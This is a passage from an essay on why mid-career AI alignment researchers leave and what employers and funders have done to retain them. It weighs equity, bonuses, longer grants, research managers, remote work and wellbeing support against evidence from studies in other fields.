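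People who choose to leave also differ from those lost at random. Unexpected deaths end strong and weak partnerships alike, whereas an alignment researcher is more likely to resign after a project has ended or a collaboration has stopped being productive. In the German data, losing a partner did no harm if the partnership had produced nothing for four years. This again suggests a smaller loss than these studies imply. But if rival employers hire the best people first, the loss will be larger. Nobody has the data to tell which tendency is stronger in alignment.

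The losses might also appear sooner in alignment. Life scientists apply for grants every three to five years, and patents take a long time to produce. Jaravel and colleagues found that the decline was gradual mainly in technologies where inventors are slow to patent, and faster elsewhere. Many alignment projects take a few months, so a team that has lost a valuable collaborator might see the difference within a year. This matters to anyone who expects AI to take over most of the research soon and would therefore ignore a loss that took eight years to develop.

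The evidence about training is harder to apply to smaller losses. The students in Waldinger's study lost supervisors who were often the best in the country, and many lost several teachers at once, with no replacements for years. A junior alignment researcher whose third-year colleague leaves usually still has her research lead, as well as fellowships, online tutorials and researchers at other organisations who may answer an email. But juniors seem to suffer most in nearly every study that can distinguish them from senior people. The youngest coauthors of stars who died lost the most, the lower earner in a pair of inventors lost more than the higher earner, and German students lost a great deal while their professors lost nothing.

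So departures probably harm juniors in alignment research too, although the size of the effect in other fields does not carry over. The harm should be greatest where the person leaving was a junior's main supervisor and nobody nearby could take over, as in a nonprofit with one lead and one experienced researcher. It should be least in a large company team with several people at that person's level. If an employer can prevent only some departures, the number of juniors who depend on a researcher is a better guide to the harm of losing her than her publication record.

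## What organisations have done to keep mid-career researchers

A mid-career researcher may leave because a company offers her several times her salary, her grant is ending, she is exhausted or badly managed, her partner has a job in another city, or she no longer agrees with her employer. A pay rise helps with the first of these but may do nothing for the others. Alignment employers have tried to address most of these causes but have published almost no results, so the better tests of ways to keep staff come from schools, a travel company and medical research.

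### What it costs to replace a fourth-year researcher

Suppose a nonprofit spends a total of $250,000 a year to employ a researcher in her fourth year. She leaves, and a beginner takes her place. Over the next three years, the beginner does 40%, 60% and then 80% as much research as she did, and costs $160,000, $190,000 and then $220,000 to employ. After that, the beginner does as much research as she did.

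A research lead, whose time costs $250 an hour, has to give the beginner more supervision than the departed researcher needed: three extra hours a week in the first year, two in the second and one in the third. The departed researcher also supervised juniors for five hours a week, and the lead takes on all of that work for the first two years and half of it in the third. Everyone works 46 weeks a year.

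| Over three years | Cost to the nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Research not done (1.2 researcher-years) | $300,000 |
| Extra supervision for the beginner (276 hours) | $69,000 |
| Supervision she used to give (575 hours) | $144,000 |
| Recruitment (100 hours of staff time at $150) | $15,000 |
| Lower pay for the beginner | −$180,000 |
| Total | $348,000 |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit would break even if it paid her about $116,000 a year extra to stay for the three years. The figures are invented, and the break-even amount depends mainly on how quickly the beginner learns. If AI agents let a beginner match her research output from the first week, it falls to $48,000. The calculation also leaves out her chance of becoming a lead, which is the main reason the field would want to keep her.

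Employers seldom know who is about to resign, so they usually have to offer a retention measure to everyone. If 20% of researchers leave each year and a measure prevents a third of those departures, it keeps one researcher a year for every 15 it covers. Using the total above, that is worth about $23,000 a year per researcher covered. A general bonus could easily cost more. A funder who cares about the whole field should value the measure less than the employer does, because many of the people who leave go to other alignment groups.

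### Equity and bonuses at AI companies

AI companies rely heavily on stock to keep people. The shares commonly vest over four years, so an employee comes to own them in instalments for as long as she stays. If a researcher joins with a grant worth $2 million and the share price rises tenfold in two years, she then owns $10 million of stock and would forfeit another $10 million by leaving. Each of the next two years is worth $5 million to her on top of her salary. After that she can leave without forfeiting any shares, unless the company has given her more.

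Cash bonuses have a similar effect when the company pays them in instalments. In August 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 research and engineering staff bonuses ranging from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, paid quarterly over two years. OpenAI has not published how many of them stayed because of the bonuses. According to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion still left in September after just a year.

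*Transfer Incentives for High-Performing Teachers* (Glazerman and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of retention payments in ten American school districts. The researchers chose at random which vacancies in low-achieving schools to offer to highly rated teachers, who would get $20,000 in instalments if they moved to the school and stayed for two years. While the payments lasted, 93% of these teachers stayed, against 70% of the teachers who filled the other vacancies in the ordinary way. After the payments stopped, the figures were 60% and 51%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

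The researchers randomised vacancies rather than teachers, so some of the gap may reflect which teachers took the offer. Still, the pattern suggests that a bonus keeps people only about as long as it runs. That may be enough for alignment. If a researcher is two years from becoming a lead and stays for a two-year bonus, she will be a lead when it ends, and the field will get at least some of the years in which she can train others.

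Staff at a private company can't easily sell their stock, so somebody who wants to buy a house may leave for an employer that pays more in cash. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes how Anthropic dealt with this in 2025, when it had a little over 800 employees. The company offered to buy up to 20% of a person's shares, up to $2 million, from anyone who had worked there for at least two years. This gave newer staff a reason to stay for two years. Former staff could also sell, so nobody had to remain at the company to benefit.

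Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its filing for the offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), allowed some existing shareholders to sell shares in it. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported that the company was also considering longer-than-usual lock-ups, periods in which shareholders may not sell. A lock-up delays the money but doesn't oblige anyone to keep working there. People who leave keep their vested shares, so only unvested shares give employees a financial reason to stay.

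The same filing created a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares carry votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights. They might slightly reassure a safety researcher who is thinking of resigning because she has no say in the company's decisions, but they give her little say.

Anthropic has also tried to hire people who would not leave over money. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) cites a report that interviewers were asking candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had reportedly worried that such large rewards would make it harder to keep employees who care about the mission. The question is sensible, but it will work less well as candidates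 learn the expected answer, and some were already paying more than $4,000 for interview coaching.

### Whether sudden wealth will speed departures

Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day the shares began trading. Little more than two weeks later, it is too soon to answer. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the staff's combined stake at a reported $232 billion among roughly 5,300 people, an average of about $44 million each. The typical stake must be far smaller, because early employees received their shares when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its present value.

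The investor Paul Kedrosky has estimated that the median Anthropic employee has been there for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Hiring alone would explain such a short tenure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people keep leaving. A company that grows steadily from 800 to 5,300 people in a year and a half doubles in size in under seven months, so even if nobody left, half its staff would have been there for less than seven months.

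Most of these newer employees probably haven't yet earned the bulk of their shares. The people who can now afford to leave are the ones who joined early, including the leads and mid-career researchers juniors depend on most. If the flotation speeds up departures, it will probably do so over the next few years, as lock-ups end and the older grants finish vesting.

Lotteries provide the cleanest evidence on what people do when they suddenly become richer, because chance decides who wins. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini and colleagues, 2017) followed Swedish winners and found that most kept working, with yearly earnings falling by only about 1% of the prize. A $500,000 winner would earn roughly $5,000 a year less. But hardly any of them won sums like those at Anthropic, and someone with $40 million has no financial need to work again.

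An alignment researcher with that much money might stop working. She might equally stay, if she came for the work, or join a nonprofit without having to think about the salary. Joining a nonprofit would help the organisations that are shortest of leads. She could also start one herself and pay for its first year. Anthropic would lose her if she did anything but stay, while the field would lose her only if she stopped working.

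### Pay outside the companies, and non-competes

Kabir calculates from Anthropic's amended filing that the average employee cost the company $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year, including stock and benefits. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, advertised salaries of up to $503,000, less than half as much, but the gap is nearly all equity. Fore gives base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers at Anthropic, so a well-funded nonprofit can match a company's salary but not its equity. The extra $116,000 a year in the example above would do little to keep someone with an offer worth a million dollars more, though it could persuade someone who wants to stay but needs to pay for a bigger flat.

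The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot offer shares and must fit its salaries into civil service pay scales, but it adds an allowance for technical staff. In 2025 it advertised jobs paying between £65,000 and £145,000, and the allowance made up more than half of the top figure. This is still modest compared with pay at the companies that compete for the same people. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving called it his favourite job so far and said that teams that produced results gained more freedom in how they worked. He still left, for family reasons.

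Some employers use non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a rival for a set time after leaving. California, where most of the big American AI companies are based, does not enforce these clauses, but Britain does within limits. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had non-competes of up to a year for some of its British staff, and that it kept paying them during that time.

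Non-competes may improve a company's retention figures, but they are probably the worst retention measure for the field. In *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011), Matt Marx found that engineers who had signed one were more likely to leave their technical specialism when they changed jobs. A safety researcher who cannot join a competitor might still go to a university, depending on the wording. If she stays at home for a year instead, she does no research and trains nobody, and much of what she knows about current models goes out of date.

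### Longer funding and senior posts

A researcher who lives on one-year grants has to win five renewals to work for six years. Suppose 15% of renewal applications fail, and half of the researchers who are turned down leave the field. After six years, 68% of a group would remain. With three-year grants, each researcher would face only one renewal in that time, and 93% would remain. The failure and departure rates are invented, and a funder that commits money for three years might reject more people at the start. But the example shows that a field can lose about a third of its grant-funded researchers even if none of them are unhappy in their work.

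*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists whose applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had narrowly failed with otherwise very similar scientists whose applications had narrowly succeeded. A narrow failure was associated with a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. Some of those scientists may have continued with other funding, so this is not an exact measure of exits from science. A failed application might well do more damage in alignment, which has fewer funders.

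Longer funding may also improve researchers' work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which then funded biologists for five years at a time, tolerated early failures and usually gave people a chance to recover before ending their funding. Its scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. Part of the difference may be due to the institute's careful selection of scientists, which matching on past record can't fully account for.

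NIH's Pathway to Independence award supports researchers at about this stage. It pays a postdoc for up to two years in somebody else's laboratory, then for up to three more in her own, usually at another institution. The money moves with her and helps her move from a junior post to a senior one. An alignment funder could copy the design by paying a fourth-year researcher for two more years with her present lead, then for three years running a small team at any organisation willing to host it. Because she would bring her own funding, she would be a cheap hire for a nonprofit with an internal limit on its salary budget.

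Universities and governments can also offer permanent posts, which most alignment nonprofits can't honestly promise because their funding runs for two or three years. A nonprofit can at least tell researchers early when their funding will end. A researcher who learns in January that her grant will end in December has time to look for another alignment job before she has to take whatever is available.

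Good researchers may also leave if the only way to be promoted is to manage people. Software companies solved this long ago by creating senior grades for engineers who manage no staff. Anthropic's "staff engineer" posts are of this kind, and Google DeepMind goes further by separating research leads from people managers. Such a track can help with the shortage of leads, but only if it rewards researchers for training juniors as well as for their own papers. Otherwise the organisation keeps the researcher but gains no supervision.

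### Research managers

At MATS, a research manager takes over much of the supervision that doesn't require deep knowledge of the project. The manager meets each fellow regularly, helps with planning and motivation, keeps the fellow and mentor in touch, and talks through what to do after the programme. Some fellows want to discuss their research in detail, others want help with their schedule, and a few mainly need someone to talk to about how hard it all is. Avery Griffin, a former research manager there, said the job includes learning in a 30-minute conversation how a person is really doing, including what they are not saying.

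Fellows estimated that help from their research managers let them get 18% more done. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, calculates that a manager with about six fellows therefore adds roughly as much as one extra fellow. Filan calls the numbers plausible but not obviously right. They come from the fellows themselves, who can only guess how they would have managed without the help. One former fellow put the improvement at more than 100%.

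For a full-time salary, a research manager adds an extra fellow's worth of output and also saves mentors' time, which is scarce. An actual extra fellow would need more of that time. In the team of five that lost its third-year researcher, the juniors needed 18 hours of supervision a week and the lead could give nine. If a research manager handled a third of the 18 hours, the team would be three hours short instead of nine. A manager who had arrived a year earlier might also have taken enough work off the third-year researcher to make her stay.

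Research management is also a way to keep some people in the field. Filan did a doctorate in AI at Berkeley, decided against a career in research, and found work that kept him talking to researchers all day. Someone in that position might otherwise have gone to a software company. But MATS wants managers with technical knowledge and research experience, and many of them have advanced degrees, so it draws on the same small pool as the research teams. Nobody has compared departures from teams with and without research managers.

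Organisations can fix a lot of bad management without creating a new post. One resident who spent the summer of 2026 at an AI safety office in the San Francisco Bay Area saw several colleagues struggle with senior people who were unclear about what they wanted and forgot to follow things up. A junior can lose a week working out what her manager meant. The same senior people could be superb in an emergency, and a field that thinks it is always in one may reward them for that and overlook their poor management.

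### Flexible work and time off

The best trial of a retention measure for office workers is probably one on working from home. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, ran it at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, with 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing and finance. Employees were allowed to work from home two days a week or not, depending on whether their birthday fell on an odd or even date. Over six months, 4.8% of those allowed to work from home quit, compared with 7.2% of the others, a fall of a third. Their performance reviews over the next two years were no worse. The fall in quitting was greatest among women, people with long commutes and people who did not manage others.

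If that held for an alignment employer, it would be worth the $23,000 per researcher calculated above and cost almost nothing. Many alignment groups already allow some work from home, so they have less to gain. Juniors who learn by sitting next to an experienced colleague may also learn less if she is there only three days a week. Fully remote work would help more with the hardest cases, such as a researcher whose partner gets a job in another country, but it is a bigger change than the one at Trip.com, and the trial provides little evidence about it.

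Part-time work can be cheap for the employer. If the fourth-year researcher drops to three days a week for three-fifths of her pay, the nonprofit gets less research but pays proportionally less for it. Its main loss is two of the five hours a week she spent supervising, or about $23,000 a year of a lead's time. By the earlier figures, the arrangement is worthwhile if it lowers her chance of leaving that year by seven percentage points. A three-month paid sabbatical costs about $62,500 and would have to lower the chance by 18 points. An effect that large is a lot to expect for a researcher picked at random, but quite possible for one who has said she is close to quitting.

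### Paying to keep people as well as to recruit them

In August 2026 Julian Hazell, who works in AI safety, argued that the field was neglecting the people it already had. Funders pay a great deal for programmes that bring in newcomers, so he wrote that they should also pay a great deal for anything that helps existing staff who are struggling and therefore less productive. He had in mind the survey in which 45% of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving because of the strain. Hazell guessed that a one-point reduction in lost productivity would be worth at least millions of dollars to the field, and maybe tens of millions.

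The lower figure is easy to check. One per cent of a year's work by 1,100 people is 11 researcher-years, or $2.75 million at $250,000 each. To reach tens of millions, the field would have to be several times larger, or its work worth several times what it costs. The amount of productivity that could be recovered is far less certain. Hazell asked Claude Fable 5 for an estimate and got 6–7% of all output, with a range from 3% to 13%. He had only skimmed the working, but he thought the true loss was probably higher.

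The resident who noticed the poor management made a related argument that month about maintenance in general. Programmes can point to the people they place, but nobody gets credit when a researcher is still doing good work after five years because she has a decent manager and a job that suits her. A funder will therefore tend to choose a proposal for another cohort of thirty over one to support existing researchers. The resident thought the field had some responsibility for people it had persuaded to change their lives, but did not want large sums diverted to wellness.

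Hazell's suggestions include a vetted list of therapists who understand the field, peer support groups, better mental-health benefits and training for managers, though he said he did not know what would work. There is little evidence so far. Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that runs free peer-led groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, thinks its programme may add four to eight productive hours a week. That would be a gain of 10–20% on a 40-hour week, which seems too large to be typical even of people who were struggling badly when they joined.

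The field may not lack therapists and coaches. One directory listed 80 providers, yet a coach who had worked with people in effective altruism for nearly five years replied to Hazell that they had received perhaps a dozen enquiries in that time, outside conferences. People may not know where to look, or those who most need help may be too busy to ask for it. Either way, listing more providers would do little by itself.

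General wellness schemes have done badly in trials. Song and Baicker, in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019), randomly chose which sites of a large American warehouse retailer would offer a programme on nutrition, exercise and stress. After 18 months the programme had made no detectable difference to absences, job performance or how long people stayed. These results don't apply to treatment for someone with depression, or to a manager no longer sending messages at midnight.

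Another reply to Hazell pointed out that postdocs report similar problems, and that in one large survey 51% had considered leaving over their mental health. If alignment researchers are unhappy for the same reasons as postdocs, such as short contracts and constant competition for the next one, longer grants might help them more than counselling. A funder can also lengthen grants for everybody at once, while counselling has to help people one by one. But some of the strain surely comes from thinking about disaster all day. Many people join and work hard because they believe the stakes are so high, so no employer can simply remove that belief.

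A cheaper idea came from a writer who had worked in another safety-critical industry, where people with the same job at competing companies met regularly to compare problems. Nobody intended these meetings as emotional support, but the writer felt much less alone with a difficult safety issue after them. The only experienced researcher at an eight-person nonprofit might value such a group highly. It would also give her contacts at other alignment employers in case the nonprofit ran out of money.

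### When someone leaves anyway

When an employer can't prevent a departure, it can sometimes reduce the damage. An advisory role like the one Irving is keeping at AISI suits a senior person whom many teams consult. For a third-year researcher, a few paid hours a month to answer questions would probably be enough, if her new employer allows it.

Shared supervision takes the least effort when it starts long before anybody resigns. A junior who gets four hours of supervision a week from one researcher could instead get three from that researcher and one from a colleague. When the main supervisor leaves, the junior still has someone who knows the project and the junior's usual mistakes. Small teams may have no second supervisor, in which case a researcher at another organisation could take that role.

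Departing researchers write better handover notes when their successors have already started and can ask questions, so employers benefit from long notice periods and from hiring before the post is empty. The two weeks' notice customary in the United States is too short for this, since it barely leaves time to advertise the job.

The employer can also hope to get her back. *In with the Old?* (Keller and colleagues, 2021) compared rehired employees with new hires at an American health care organisation. The rehired employees did better, especially in jobs that needed a lot of coordination. A researcher who spends two years at an AI company may return knowing far more about large models than she could have learned at a nonprofit. Whether she returns may depend on how her colleagues treated her when she resigned, and on whether the nonprofit can pay her enough by then.

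### Keeping people who ought to go

All these measures can keep researchers in jobs they should leave. A researcher may stay two more years for her shares even if her project has stopped being useful, she is better suited to policy, or she thinks her employer is making AI more dangerous. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, but others with the same doubts may have waited. An employer that measures retention will count those who waited as successes, even though their junior colleagues are learning from people who no longer believe in the work.

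Departures have also created some of the field's employers. Anthropic would not exist if OpenAI had kept everyone in 2020, and Irving would not be starting an alignment nonprofit if AISI had kept him. Setbacks can be useful too. In the NIH study, scientists who narrowly missed a grant and carried on later produced more influential work than the narrow winners, and Wang and his co-authors did not think that weaker scientists dropping out could fully explain the difference. These examples do not justify treating people badly, since the same rejections drove other scientists out of the system, but they count against the assumption that a field improves with every person it keeps.

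The objection is much stronger against some measures than others. Unvested shares and non-competes penalise a researcher for leaving, whatever her reasons. A competent manager or a three-day week makes the job better, but someone who has outgrown it will still leave. Funding that moves with the researcher, like the NIH award, keeps her in the field without tying her to one employer. Nonprofits may dislike this because they could spend three years training someone who then takes her funding elsewhere. A funder could pay part of the award to the organisation that trained her, which would give its leads a reason to prepare people to leave.
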